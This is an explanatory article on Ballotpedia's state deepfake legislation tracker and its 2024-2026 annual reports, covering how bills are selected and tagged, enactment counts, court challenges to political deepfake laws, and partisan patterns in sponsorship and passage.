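# Ballotpedia's AI Deepfake Legislation Tracker and its annual reports on state deepfake laws

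## What the tracker is and how a bill gets into it

Ballotpedia's AI Deepfake Legislation Tracker is a free online database of deepfake bills filed in American state legislatures since 2019. Ballotpedia, a nonprofit online encyclopedia of American politics, launched it on 27 June 2024 and has used it to publish a *State of Deepfake Legislation* report each summer since. By the third report, 49 of the 50 states had passed at least one deepfake law (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*).

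Ballotpedia defines a deepfake as a video, image or audio file made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to realistically portray something that did not happen. It quotes the US Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, as explaining that the maker typically feeds hundreds or thousands of images into a neural network, a computer system loosely modelled on the brain, until it can recognise and rebuild patterns in them, usually faces. Ballotpedia's definition has barely changed since the launch. Read strictly, it excludes AI-written text and footage faked with ordinary editing software.

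### The organisation behind it

Leslie Graves, a Wisconsin resident, set up the Lucy Burns Institute in December 2006 after several officials ignored her requests for public records. The institute is a tax-exempt charity in Middleton, Wisconsin. It sponsors Ballotpedia and has done business under that name since 2016, according to Ballotpedia's *Lucy Burns Institute* page. Volunteers built the encyclopedia at first, but paid staff now write it. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that the team has roughly 90 people and that Graves is still chief executive.

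The money comes from individual and foundation donations, research services, data sales and advertising. The institute does not disclose its donors, though tax filings reveal some of them. InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups and their funders, lists Donors Capital Fund, the Searle Freedom Trust and the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, all conservative funders, as notable donors during the 2010s. AllSides' *Ballotpedia*, a profile from a company that rates media outlets for political bias, reports a more recent gift of about $3.2 million in 2024 from DonorsTrust, which describes its donors as conservative- and libertarian-minded. That grant went to general operations and to work on school board and district elections. AllSides still rates Ballotpedia "Center", with medium confidence, using a method that considers content but not funding.

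Ballotpedia describes its tracker as "guaranteed to be neutral, unbiased, and nonpartisan" on its *Legislation trackers videos* page. Nobody can really guarantee that, and the critical website SFOF Exposed objects that Ballotpedia asks users to trust its editorial decisions while giving limited information about its funding. But a bill database leaves less room for slant than an encyclopedia article does, because legislatures publish each bill's number, sponsors and votes, and anyone can check them. Staff still use judgement when they decide which bills to include and how to label them.

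Graves explained the tracker's purpose in PBS's *The Pathfinder* (2024), a monthly column on American civics. The rich and well connected, Graves wrote, can already pay lawyers, advocacy groups and political professionals to watch any bill in any legislature. Ballotpedia's trackers would give everyone else "billionaire-level information on a beer budget", at no charge. In its launch announcement, Ballotpedia (2024) promised access without a login and named voters, reporters, researchers and activists among the trackers' users. Ballotpedia runs similar free databases on election law, the powers of government agencies, and environmental, social and governance investing. It also sells topical legislation tracking to clients through its *Buy Political Data* page.

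### One bill's route into the database

A bill becomes law in much the same way in most states. A member files it, a committee examines and may rewrite it, and the full chamber votes. The second chamber then repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. Finally, the governor signs or vetoes the bill.

Oklahoma's House Bill 3642 of 2024 went through this process in under three months. The Oklahoma Legislature's *Bill Information for HB 3642* (2024) records a first reading in the House on 5 February, with Representative Toni Hasenbeck as author. The bill went to the Rules Committee, moved to a criminal-law committee a week later, and left committee on 22 February with a substitute text. The House amended it again and passed it 81 to 0 on 7 March. The Senate passed it 42 to 0 on 17 April, and the governor approved it on 23 April.

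The bill widened the legal definition of child pornography to cover computer-generated or altered images of children, as the Oklahoma Attorney General (2024) explained on the day of the Senate vote. It also rewrote related definitions, including that of obscenity, and made possession of each image a separate crime. Ballotpedia featured the bill as an example of deepfake legislation when it launched the tracker. *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker* (Yanora, 2024) announced a podcast interview with Hasenbeck about the bill.

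To find such bills among the many thousands that states consider each year, Ballotpedia combines automated keyword searches, manual review, and ongoing adjustments based on the search results and the news, according to its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). HB 3642 shows why keyword searches aren't enough. Its official title refers to crimes, obscenity and child pornography, and contains neither "deepfake" nor "artificial intelligence". Another bill from the same session, Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3865* (2024), proposed to extend the same body of law to pornography "generated via artificial intelligence" and used those words in its title. A search of titles for "artificial intelligence" would catch HB 3865 but miss HB 3642. A search of full texts for "computer-generated" would probably catch HB 3642, but it would also return bills about things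 like computer-generated invoices, so somebody has to read the results.

Ballotpedia says its trackers capture "any bill introduced on the given topic". This claim is hard for outsiders to check, and the search is hard to repeat, because the 2025 report doesn't list the keywords used or give a rule for borderline cases.

The deepfake tracker may well run on the same automated feed as Ballotpedia's election-law tracker, which the bill-data company BillTrack50 supplies, but neither of two relevant BillTrack50 pages confirms it. For the election-law tracker, Ballotpedia built its own interface, tags and summaries on top of the feed. BillTrack50's *Improving Access to Election Legislation* adds that Ballotpedia is extending this approach to other areas, but does not name deepfakes. The other page, Rogers (2024), is BillTrack50's July 2024 repost of the deepfake tracker's launch announcement,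 and it does not mention supplying the data.

Once a bill is in the tracker, staff review it, tag it by subject, write a plain-language summary and update its status as it moves. Under Ballotpedia's definitions, HB 3642 fits at least the tags "pornographic material", "child sexual abuse material" and "criminal penalties". Databases also have to choose which date to treat as the date of enactment. AGORA's *Oklahoma H 3642 (Oklahoma Law on Obscenity and Child Pornography)* (2024), an entry in another database of AI laws, gives 1 November 2024, the day the law took effect. Ballotpedia was already describing the bill as approved in June. Counting laws only once they took effect would have left HB 3642 out of the first annual report.

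Two further political labels cover the sponsors' party and control of the state government. The party label can be Democratic, Republican or bipartisan. *OK HB3642* (2024), a page from another bill-tracking service, LegiScan, shows four Republican sponsors and one Democrat, with Republicans as the principal authors in both chambers. The bill is bipartisan if every sponsor counts, but Republican if only the principal authors do. The 2025 report does not define the rule for assigning this label. For state control, a *trifecta* means that one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, as Republicans did in Oklahoma in 2024. A state where neither party holds all three has a *divided government*.

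Many legislatures work in two-year terms and let bills that did not pass in the first year remain under consideration in the second. Ballotpedia calls these *carried-over* bills and lists them in the second year alongside the new ones. A bill filed in 2024 and still pending in 2025 can therefore appear in the activity for both years. HB 3642 began and finished in one session, so it was not carried over.

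### Why the tracker starts in 2019

The database covers only bills in state legislatures. The annual reports mention federal proposals and court rulings as background, but the state totals exclude acts of Congress.

The tracker starts in 2019 because state legislators first used the term "deepfake" in bills that year. In 2018, US senators considered three bills that mentioned deepfakes. Ballotpedia also points out that two other organisations that follow state legislation, the National Conference of State Legislatures and MultiState, date the first state laws on deepfake pornography to 2019.

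Laws against fabricated images are older than that. In 1996 Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which covered any computer-generated picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court found parts of it overbroad in 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. In 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which covered computer-generated images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. States have passed laws with similar wording since the 1990s. Including all of them would have filled the database with statutes from before modern AI, so Ballotpedia includes bills with such language only if they were introduced in 2019 or later.

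This rule is practical, but it means that two states with the same law can be counted differently. Suppose that one state banned computer-generated child abuse images in 1998 and has left the statute alone, while another adopted the same words in 2023. Only the second has a deepfake law on the tracker, even if prosecutors in both can bring the same charges. *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year* (Ryan, 2026) named Alaska, Missouri and Ohio as the states still without deepfake laws that April, meaning that none of them had passed a qualifying law since 2019, though they could still have older statutes. HB 3642 regulates computer-generated images in the older manner, but it qualifies because it is a 2024 bill.

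### The category tags

Ballotpedia sorts the bills with 19 tags, five of which subdivide a broader tag. The definitions below paraphrase those in the 2025 report.

| Group | Tag | What the bill deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Political communications | Deepfakes in political messages such as campaign advertisements |
| | Political deepfake ban | A prohibition on distributing political deepfakes |
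| | Pre-election political deepfake ban | A prohibition that applies for a set period before an election |
| | Political deepfake ban with disclosure exception | A rule that political deepfakes are legal only with a disclosure |
| Sexual material | Pornographic material | Deepfakes of explicit sexual acts or other sensitive content |
| | Child sexual abuse material | The same, where the content involves minors |
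| Fraud | Consumer protection, fraud, or extortion | Protection of consumers, and deepfakes as a means of fraud or extortion |
| Rights and reputation | Property, labor, or creative rights | Deepfakes that infringe on any of these rights |
| | Defamation | Defamatory uses of deepfakes |
| Technology companies | Tech entity regulation | Rules for makers of deepfake software and for platforms where deepfakes circulate |
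| | Watermark requirement | An embedded mark or other record of a file's origin |
| Public institutions | Evidence authenticity | Fake evidence in law enforcement |
| | Public education programs or requirements | Duties or programmes for schools and teachers |
| Form of the measure | Resolution | A formal statement by a legislature |
| | Study | A report, task force or working group |
| Legal tool | Criminal penalties | Prosecution by the state |
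| | Civil penalties | Penalties outside criminal law, such as fines |
| | Private cause of action | A right for individuals to sue |
| | Satire or parody exception | An explicit exemption for satire or parody |

The "pornographic material" tag covers what Ballotpedia elsewhere calls laws on sexually explicit deepfakes. It applies to both nonconsensual intimate images of adults and images of children, so the narrower tag for child sexual abuse material is useful.

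Some of the definitions are broader than their names suggest. The penalty tags apply to any bill "establishing or modifying" a penalty, so a bill that reduced a punishment would get the same tag as one that created it. Ballotpedia also counts some laws as deepfake laws even if they don't prohibit anything. For example, Washington's SB 5838, the other bill Yanora featured at the launch, set up a task force on artificial intelligence whose topics included deepfakes.

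Most bills need more than one tag because they have both a subject and some means of enforcement. A bill can also fall under several subjects. One that banned undisclosed campaign deepfakes in the 60 days before an election could carry all four political tags. Adding up the topic totals therefore does not give the total number of bills. In the April 2026 update, Ryan counted 169 introduced bills on sexually explicit deepfakes, 74 on political communications and 53 on technology companies. These figures add up to 296, but they may include some bills more than once, and they exclude bills with none of the three tags.

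### Searching the tracker, and what the reports add

According to *State Legislation Databases* (2024), a guide from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, users can search the tracker by keyword or bill number and filter by state, topic, current status, date of the latest action, legislative session, party of the sponsors and party control of the state. For example, a search for 2024 bills on child sexual abuse material that became law in Republican trifectas should return HB 3642. Each bill has a page with its details and a summary, as Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* overview notes. The tracker also has a map of introduced and enacted bills by state, and running totals by party and status. Ballotpedia advertises the tracker as "real-time", but its page of instructional videos describes the updates as daily, which is probably more accurate.

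Each annual report takes a snapshot of the tracker in the middle of the year and compares it with earlier years. The first came out with the tracker, and Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2024 Annual Report* (2024) page describes it as an analysis of current legislation and a survey of historical trends. The 2025 edition has a table of enacted and vetoed bills, charts of the most common topics since 2019, and breakdowns by party. It also includes information that a user would otherwise have to find by reading each bill, such as how many states restrict political deepfakes only near an election and how many allow them with a disclosure.

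The main counts of state laws in the 2024 report had a cut-off of 21 June, and the 2025 report had a cut-off of 10 July. If a governor signs a deepfake bill in August, the live tracker changes, but the law doesn't appear in a report until the following summer.

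## What the three annual reports count

The reports count bills that legislators introduced, bills that became law before the cut-off, and states with at least one law on a given subject. These numbers can move in different directions. By July 2026, for example, states had passed fewer deepfake laws that year than they had by the same point in 2025, but more states than ever had at least one.

### Findings from 2024 to 2026

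Legislators had introduced 294 deepfake bills in 2024 by the first report's cut-off of 21 June, according to Yanora. Forty-four states considered at least one, and New York considered the most, with 36. Twenty-nine states had a law on sexually explicit deepfakes and 17 had one on political deepfakes. Sixty percent of the deepfake laws enacted since 2019 dated from 2024.

The second report covers laws enacted through 10 July 2025. States had enacted 64 deepfake laws that year, compared with 52 by the same date in 2024. Ballotpedia counted 174 since 2019. Forty-six states had new or carried-over bills in 2025, and New York and Texas introduced 34 each. Governors vetoed three bills, bringing the total vetoed since 2019 to seven. Forty-seven states now had at least one deepfake law (Bonatesta, 2025, *Forty-seven states have enacted deepfake legislation since 2019*). California had passed 18,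 Texas 10, and New York and Utah eight each.

Congress was meanwhile considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models. Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025), the press release for the second report, warned that the ban would have stopped every state from enacting or enforcing its own deepfake laws. This may overstate the ban's effect, since one proposed amendment, later withdrawn, would have exempted general laws such as those on child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

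Ballotpedia released the third report on 30 July 2026. Ryan wrote that states had enacted 58 deepfake laws so far that year, down from 64 "by the same point in 2025". The second report gives the same figure of 64 for 10 July 2025, so the 2026 cut-off was probably around 10 July too. Ryan had counted only 15 laws at the start of April, so states enacted most of the 58 between then and the cut-off.

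In April 2026, only Alaska, Missouri and Ohio were missing from the list. By August, every state except Ohio and New Mexico had a law on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). The two states that joined the list in 2026 must therefore be Alaska and Missouri. New Mexico already had a deepfake law on another subject, so Ohio is the only state with none.

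The table combines the three reports' figures with two counts that Ballotpedia published between reports, in January and April 2026. Ballotpedia used the January 2025 figures as the starting point in its second report.

| Date | States with a sexually explicit deepfake law | States with a political deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 29 | 17 |
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
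| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| April 2026 | 46 | 31 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

Thirteen states passed their first law on sexually explicit deepfakes in the first half of 2025, the largest jump in the table. Only five states were then left without one, so the count could not rise much further. Political deepfake laws can still spread to more states. Maine, Tennessee and Vermont passed theirs in early 2026, and two more states followed by July.

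Ballotpedia also counts the states whose laws on sexually explicit deepfakes cover both adults and children. There were 12 in June 2024, 33 in July 2025 and 36 in July 2026. Ballotpedia's overview page gave only 18 in January 2026, which is inconsistent with these counts. The most likely explanation is that staff updated the page's other figures but not this one.

### The 950% headline

Ballotpedia launched the tracker with a press release entitled *Deepfake-Related Bills Have Increased 950% Over the Previous Five-Year Average* (2024). The calculation compares the 294 bills of 2024 with an average of 28 a year from 2019 to 2023:

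(294 − 28) ÷ 28 = 9.5, or 950%

Legislators introduced 266 more bills than in an average earlier year, or 10.5 times as many. The percentage is correct, but it is so large mainly because the earlier average was only 28. If that average had been 100, the same 266 extra bills would have been a 266% increase.

The average also doesn't show any growth between 2019 and 2023. It implies about 140 bills over the five years, and probably more of them came in the later years, because such bills were new in 2019. If 80 of the 140 came in 2023, for example, the rise from 2023 to 2024 would be about 270%, which is still steep but much less startling.

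The headline figure of 950% compares less than half of 2024 with five full years. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas also meet only in odd-numbered years, so they had no regular session in 2024. Both facts lower the 2024 total. Deepfake bills clearly surged that year, but 950% is a poor guide to year-to-year growth. It also describes bills, most of which fail. States had enacted 52 deepfake laws by 10 July 2024, fewer than one for every five bills introduced.

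### What the mid-year cut-off leaves out

Ballotpedia's figures imply that states enacted about a third of their 2024 deepfake laws after that year's report closed. Of the 174 laws enacted between 2019 and 10 July 2025, 82%, or about 143, dated from 2024 or 2025. Subtracting the 64 from 2025 leaves about 79 for all of 2024. States had enacted 52 of those by 10 July 2024, so about 27 came later.

California's governor signed two of them, both on election deepfakes, on 17 September 2024, and Massachusetts enacted another on 20 November. The same thing happened the next year. 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* reported that Michigan's governor signed two bills on sexually explicit deepfakes on 26 August 2025. Michigan probably accounts for the rise from 45 to 46 states in the table. The article called Michigan the 48th state with a deepfake law, but Ballotpedia had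 already included it in its count of 47.

States had enacted 58 laws by July 2026, six (9%) fewer than the 64 enacted by a year earlier. Laws passed later in the year could close that gap, so the July count doesn't establish that 2026 is a slowdown. In 2024, states passed more than 24 laws after the cut-off.

Legislative calendars also distort the comparison between 2025 and 2026. Texas, one of the two states with the most bills in 2025, had no regular session in 2026, nor did Montana, Nevada or North Dakota. A fairer comparison is with 2024, when those four legislatures were also out of session. The count rose 12% from 2024 to 2026, from 52 to 58. The "record pace" of 2025 needs the same correction, because the 23% rise that Ballotpedia advertised compared a year when Texas had a regular session with one when it didn't.

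The 2026 summary allows only a rough estimate of how many laws states passed in the second half of 2025. Ryan reports that 87% of the laws were enacted in 2024 or later. About 31 laws are older than that, which suggests a total of roughly 240 by July 2026, and about 70 for the whole of 2025. That would mean states passed very few laws in the second half of 2025. But the percentages are rounded, and small changes in them change the estimate a lot, so the true figure for 2025 could be close to 90.

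States had passed slightly fewer deepfake laws by July 2026 than by July 2025, but the figures don't yet establish a real slowdown. One would not be surprising, because 48 states already cover sexually explicit deepfakes, and most new laws on the subject will have to amend or extend existing ones.

### What the laws do

Of the 64 deepfake laws enacted by 10 July 2025, 42 dealt with sexually explicit deepfakes, nine with technology companies and eight with political communications. These categories cover at most 59 laws, so at least five dealt only with other subjects, such as fraud or property rights.

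Only 13 of the 42 laws on sexual material were a state's first on the subject. The other 29 came from states that already had such a law or from new states that passed more than one. A state might, for example, ban AI-generated images of children one year and nonconsensual images of adults the next. Michigan's 2025 laws are of the second kind. They prohibit making AI-generated sexual imagery of a real person without that person's written consent, and violations can bring jail time and be charged as felonies. By contrast, seven of the eight political deepfake laws passed in 2025 were a state's first.

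Political deepfake laws are also usually much weaker than bans. Federal law does not yet regulate AI deepfakes in political advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview from the law firm Wiley, so the rules depend on the state. Most states allow a political deepfake if it carries a notice that AI generated or altered it. Louisiana, for instance, requires notices on certain advertisements that falsely depict candidates and on campaign calls that imitate public figures' voices. An advertisement that falsely shows a candidate confessing to a bribe can stay in circulation with such a notice, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026).

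According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* (2026), some states require a disclaimer on any content that AI has generated or modified. Others require one only if the content is materially deceptive or depicts something that never occurred. Colorado also requires the file's metadata, the information stored with it, to include the name of the AI tool and the date and time of creation.

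Many political deepfake laws apply only around elections. Ten of the 17 states with such laws had this limit in June 2024, and 18 of 28 did in July 2025. Montana's law covers the 60 days before an election, and Colorado's covers the 90 days before a general election. California's covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after.

A few states ban certain political deepfakes even if they carry a notice. In June 2024 only Minnesota and Texas did so. Ballotpedia counted three states in 2025, including California, and four in 2026. The fourth is probably Maryland, which the Kansas Press Association article lists with Minnesota and Texas as having such bans.

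### Laws that no longer apply

All the totals so far count enacted laws, so a state stays in Ballotpedia's count even if its law expires or a court blocks it. Ryan noted in July 2026 that the political deepfake laws of Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. If the 33 states include both, as the wording suggests, that leaves 31. A court had also struck down California's law, so at most 30 states had such a law in effect.

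Massachusetts enacted its law two weeks after the 2024 general election, with a clause that repealed the relevant section on 1 February 2025, about ten weeks later. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, reported in August 2026 that replacement bills from the state House were stuck in the Senate, which left voters without protection for that year's midterm elections. Ryan doesn't say why Hawaii's law ended.

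California's law, AB 2839, failed in court. It banned knowingly distributing certain materially deceptive election content with malice, and took effect as soon as the governor signed it. It also let anyone who received such content sue for damages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued on the day of the signing. The governor had publicly condemned one of his videos, which was labelled as parody and used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice.

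Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024 while the case continued, and ruled against all of it on 29 August 2025. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the lawyers who represent Kohls, gives his reasons. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, that its terms were too vague for speakers to know what was illegal, and that it restricted far more speech than protecting elections required, since the state could have relied on fact-checking and replies. California argued that the law merely required satirists to add a label, but he found that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and was an undue burden. This finding could cause problems for other states, because most of their laws also depend on a notice, though many exempt satire.

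California appealed on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The other side, including Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble, answered in March, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026). The case was still on appeal when Ryan described it in July, but it may be less about AB 2839 than that description suggests. According to the institute's summary, the March brief defends the ruling against AB 2655, a companion law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez had held that a federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts overrides AB 2655.

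The lawyers' page and Ballotpedia also differ on how far the August 2025 order reaches. According to Ballotpedia, it permanently blocks enforcement of AB 2839. According to the lawyers' page, it bars applying the law to the people and companies that sued.

Montana's law went before a federal court after the 2026 report. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent out campaign material with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) covered the arguments in August. Ambarian's *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (2026) reported that a judge restricted enforcement in September, shortly before the November election.

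### Enforcement: the Colorado case

A law that is fully in force may change little until someone uses it. Colorado passed its political deepfake law in 2024, and the first complaint to meet the filing deadline came on 5 August 2026, 90 days before the general election. Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator running for re-election, filed it against the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank.

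The dispute was over a 45-second video about Proposition NN, a ballot measure that would let the state keep more tax revenue and spend it on education. Kipp had sponsored the bill that put it on the ballot. In the video, an AI-generated Kipp, playing a grocery cashier, refuses to give a customer their change and says management is keeping it for education. A small notice reading "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" appears for about three seconds.

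Kipp argued that this was not the disclosure the law requires. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law* reports that the law requires a set statement that the video falsely appears to be authentic, in text about as large as the rest, with the information also included in the metadata. A missing disclosure can lead to civil penalties, and candidates can also take legal action, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Deepfake Guidance Document*. The secretary of state's office decided on 19 August to investigate, and the video was still online five days later.

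By October, CBS News was treating the complaint as a precedent in *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026). On 25 November, Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported that a state hearing officer had dismissed it, ruling that the video was parody and satire. The size and wording of the notice no longer mattered because the statute, in FindLaw's copy, "does not apply to media content that constitutes satire or parody". Kipp cannot refile the complaint. Two other deepfake complaints in the state were still waiting for review.

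## What the figures show about the two parties

Democrats sponsor more deepfake bills than Republicans do, but in the first half of 2025 Republican-controlled states enacted more deepfake laws. The tracker can show both patterns because it labels each bill by its sponsors' party and by the party that controls the state. A Democrat's bill in Texas, for example, counts as Democratic by sponsor and Republican by state control.

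The two measures are easy to confuse because some of their totals happen to match. By 10 July 2025, states with Democratic trifectas had enacted 15 deepfake laws that year, and 15 laws had Democratic sponsorship, but these were not necessarily the same laws.

### Who sponsors the bills

The table combines sponsorship figures from Yanora for 2024 and from Ballotpedia's second report for 2025. The bill counts include bills carried over from the previous year. Dividing the 2025 laws by the 2025 bills gives an approximate passage rate, which for bipartisan bills is 28% (30 ÷ 106).

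| Sponsors | Bills, 2024 | Bills, 2025 | Laws by 10 July 2025 | Passage rate, 2025 | Laws, 2019 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 127 | 141 | 15 | 11% | 47 |
| Republican | 80 | 88 | 14 | 16% | 34 |
| Bipartisan | 111 | 106 | 30 | 28% | 83 |

Yanora wrote that Democrats sponsored "the majority" of the 2024 bills, but they sponsored 127 of 318, which was the largest share at 40%. Legislators introduced only 294 bills in 2024, so the total of 318 probably includes about two dozen carried over from 2023.

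Bipartisan bills made up about a third of the bills in 2025 and about half of the laws. Of the bills with sponsors from only one party, 13% became law, and bipartisan bills were more than twice as likely to pass. These figures don't prove that adding a sponsor from the other party helps a bill pass. Legislators may sign on to bills that already look likely to pass, and many single-party bills come from members of the minority party, who often struggle to get their bills voted on.

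The sponsor figures cover only 59 of the 64 laws enacted by July 2025, and 164 of the 174 enacted since 2019. Ballotpedia's report doesn't explain the gap. The missing laws most likely had no sponsor with a party label. Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan, and committees in some states file bills in their own name. A law can also pass as part of a budget, as New York's election deepfake law did in April 2024, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker* of state bills on election deepfakes. Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that supports such laws.

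### Which states pass them

When Ballotpedia groups the bills by which party controls the state, it gives only percentages. In 2024, 46% were in states with Democratic trifectas, 38% in states with Republican trifectas and 16% in states with divided governments. In 2025 the shares were 43%, 38% and 20%, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

These shares give a rough passage rate for 2025. The sponsor figures add up to 335 bills, and 38% of them, or about 127, were in states with Republican trifectas. Those states enacted 37 laws, a passage rate of about 29%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

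| State control | States, 2025 | Bills, 2025 (approx.) | Laws by 10 July 2025 | Passage rate | Laws per state | Laws, 2019 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican trifecta | 23 | 127 | 37 | 29% | 1.6 | 80 |
| Democratic trifecta | 15 | 144 | 15 | 10% | 1.0 | 69 |
| Divided government | 12 | 67 | 12 | 18% | 1.0 | 25 |

The number of trifectas matches the 38 that the Social Science Research Council (2024) expected for the 2025 sessions, down from 40 in 2024. The passage rates may be a percentage point or two too high, because the 335 bills probably leave out some with no party label.

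The passage rate in Republican trifectas was almost three times that in Democratic trifectas, but this does not by itself show that Republican states are keener to regulate deepfakes. They passed only 1.6 times as many laws per state. The rest of the gap comes from the number of bills, since Democratic trifectas considered nearly ten per state and Republican trifectas five or six. A state that files many bills and passes one will have a low passage rate, even if its law is as strong as any other state's.

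The two states with the most bills, New York and Texas, don't explain the gap between the parties' enactment rates. New York legislators had 34 bills in 2025, nearly a quarter of the total for Democratic trifectas. Even if none of the 15 Democratic-trifecta laws came from New York, leaving the state out would raise the Democratic rate only from 10% to 14%. Texas also had 34 bills, so a fair test should leave it out too. Texas had enacted ten deepfake laws since 2019, at least one of them before 2025, so the Republican rate without it would be between 30% and 40%.

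Some of the bills are also duplicates. Legislators often file companion bills, matching versions in the two chambers, and usually only one becomes law. Legislators merge others into a larger bill. Public Citizen shows four Illinois bills on election deepfakes merging into one election bill in May 2026, and five New York bills failing in June 2024, two months after the budget had dealt with the subject. Republican states have duplicates as well. Idaho's 2024 law was the third version that legislators had filed that winter.

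Carried-over bills also lower the rate, because a mid-year count groups pending bills with failed ones. Public Citizen lists six New York entries from 2025 that remained pending until June 2026 and then failed, so the low rate proved reasonably accurate in this case.

### How the calendar affects the comparison

The mid-year cut-off leaves out more laws from Democratic states than from Republican ones. The clearest case is California, where Public Citizen lists five election deepfake laws since 2019. The governor signed all five in September or October. Bonatesta reported that California had 18 deepfake laws of all kinds in July 2025, and Ryan reported 21 by the following April.

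Public Citizen's dates for 2024 show the same pattern. From January to June, states enacted 15 election deepfake laws, six of them in Democratic trifectas. From August to December, they enacted six more, five of them in Democratic trifectas (three in California and one each in Delaware and Massachusetts) and one in New Hampshire.

The split between the parties can be even more lopsided in late summer. In one week of August 2026, when only six legislatures were in session, legislatures acted on 26 bills about elections in general, according to a weekly digest from Ballotpedia (2026). Twenty-one of the bills were in Democratic trifectas, five in states with divided governments and none in Republican trifectas.

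Odd-numbered years favour Republican totals for a different reason. Four states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and three of them (Montana, North Dakota and Texas) were Republican trifectas in 2025. The fourth, Nevada, had a divided government. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that Democratic trifectas had enacted 37.7% of 2026's election laws by 14 August, roughly double their share in 2025, which suggests how much the balance can move. The calendar is probably not the only cause, since Virginia also became a Democratic trifecta in January 2026.

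Ballotpedia's totals make one full-year comparison possible. Subtracting the 2025 laws from the totals since 2019 leaves the laws from the six complete years up to the end of 2024:

- Democratic trifectas: 69 − 15 = 54
- Republican trifectas: 80 − 37 = 43
- Divided governments: 25 − 12 = 13

Democratic trifectas had therefore passed more laws than Republican ones until 2025, even though there were fewer of them. Without California, they would not have been ahead in total, but they would still have passed slightly more laws per state, based on the number of trifectas in 2024. The Republican lead in the overall total comes entirely from the first half of 2025, and some of that surge may have been Republican states catching up.

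Laws passed late in 2025 could also have closed the gap in laws per state. If Republican trifectas passed no more, Democratic trifectas needed nine more to reach 1.6 each, and California alone probably passed three. Matching the Republican passage rate would have taken about 27 more laws, which is much less likely.

Ballotpedia's *State of Election Administration Legislation 2025 Year End Report* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It covers a complete year, and its totals still lean Republican. The four states with the most new election laws were all Republican trifectas, as were eight of the top ten. But election administration is a separate subject on which the parties have their own priorities, so this is only weak evidence about deepfakes.

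Republican states passed more deepfake laws per state than Democratic states in early 2025, and a larger share of their bills. That doesn't mean they were more eager to legislate, because Democratic states filed more bills per state, passed more laws in the previous six years, and tend to finish legislating later in the year. Ryan's July 2026 summary of the third report doesn't divide that year's 58 laws by party.

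### Election deepfakes by state control

Public Citizen lists eight election deepfake laws from the first seven months of 2025, the same number Ballotpedia counted by 10 July. Three came from Republican trifectas (Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota) and three from divided governments (Kentucky, Nevada and Pennsylvania). The other two were companion House and Senate bills from Rhode Island, a Democratic trifecta. Companion bills can therefore inflate the number of laws as well as the number of bills.

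Five more states followed in the first half of 2026. Louisiana and Tennessee were Republican trifectas, Maine and Maryland were Democratic ones, and Vermont had a divided government. That makes 12 new states in 18 months, matching the rise from 21 to 33 in Ballotpedia's count. Of the 12, five were Republican trifectas, four had divided governments and three were Democratic trifectas, so neither party dominated.

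### Whether deepfake law is bipartisan

Public Citizen writes that election deepfake legislation "has received bipartisan support in every state where it has passed". Its *Tracker* of laws on intimate deepfakes says only that states usually pass such laws with bipartisan support. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, an analysis from a University of Denver group that follows state AI bills, says that deepfakes are not a partisan issue and suggests that they may be the AI issue with the "most bipartisan" response from legislatures.

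Ballotpedia's figures show that about half of state deepfake laws are bipartisan, in the sense that both parties sponsored the bill. This was true of 30 of the 59 laws with a party label in 2025, and 83 of 164 since 2019. That is a lot of cooperation, but the other half had sponsors from only one party.

States with Republican trifectas enacted 37 laws in the first half of 2025. Nationwide, only 14 laws had Republican sponsors alone, and five had no party label. Even if all 19 of those laws came from Republican trifectas, at least 18 of the 37 must have had a Democratic sponsor. Democratic trifectas enacted 15 laws, and 15 laws nationwide had only Democratic sponsors. These could be the same laws, so the figures don't show whether any law in a Democratic trifecta had a Republican sponsor.

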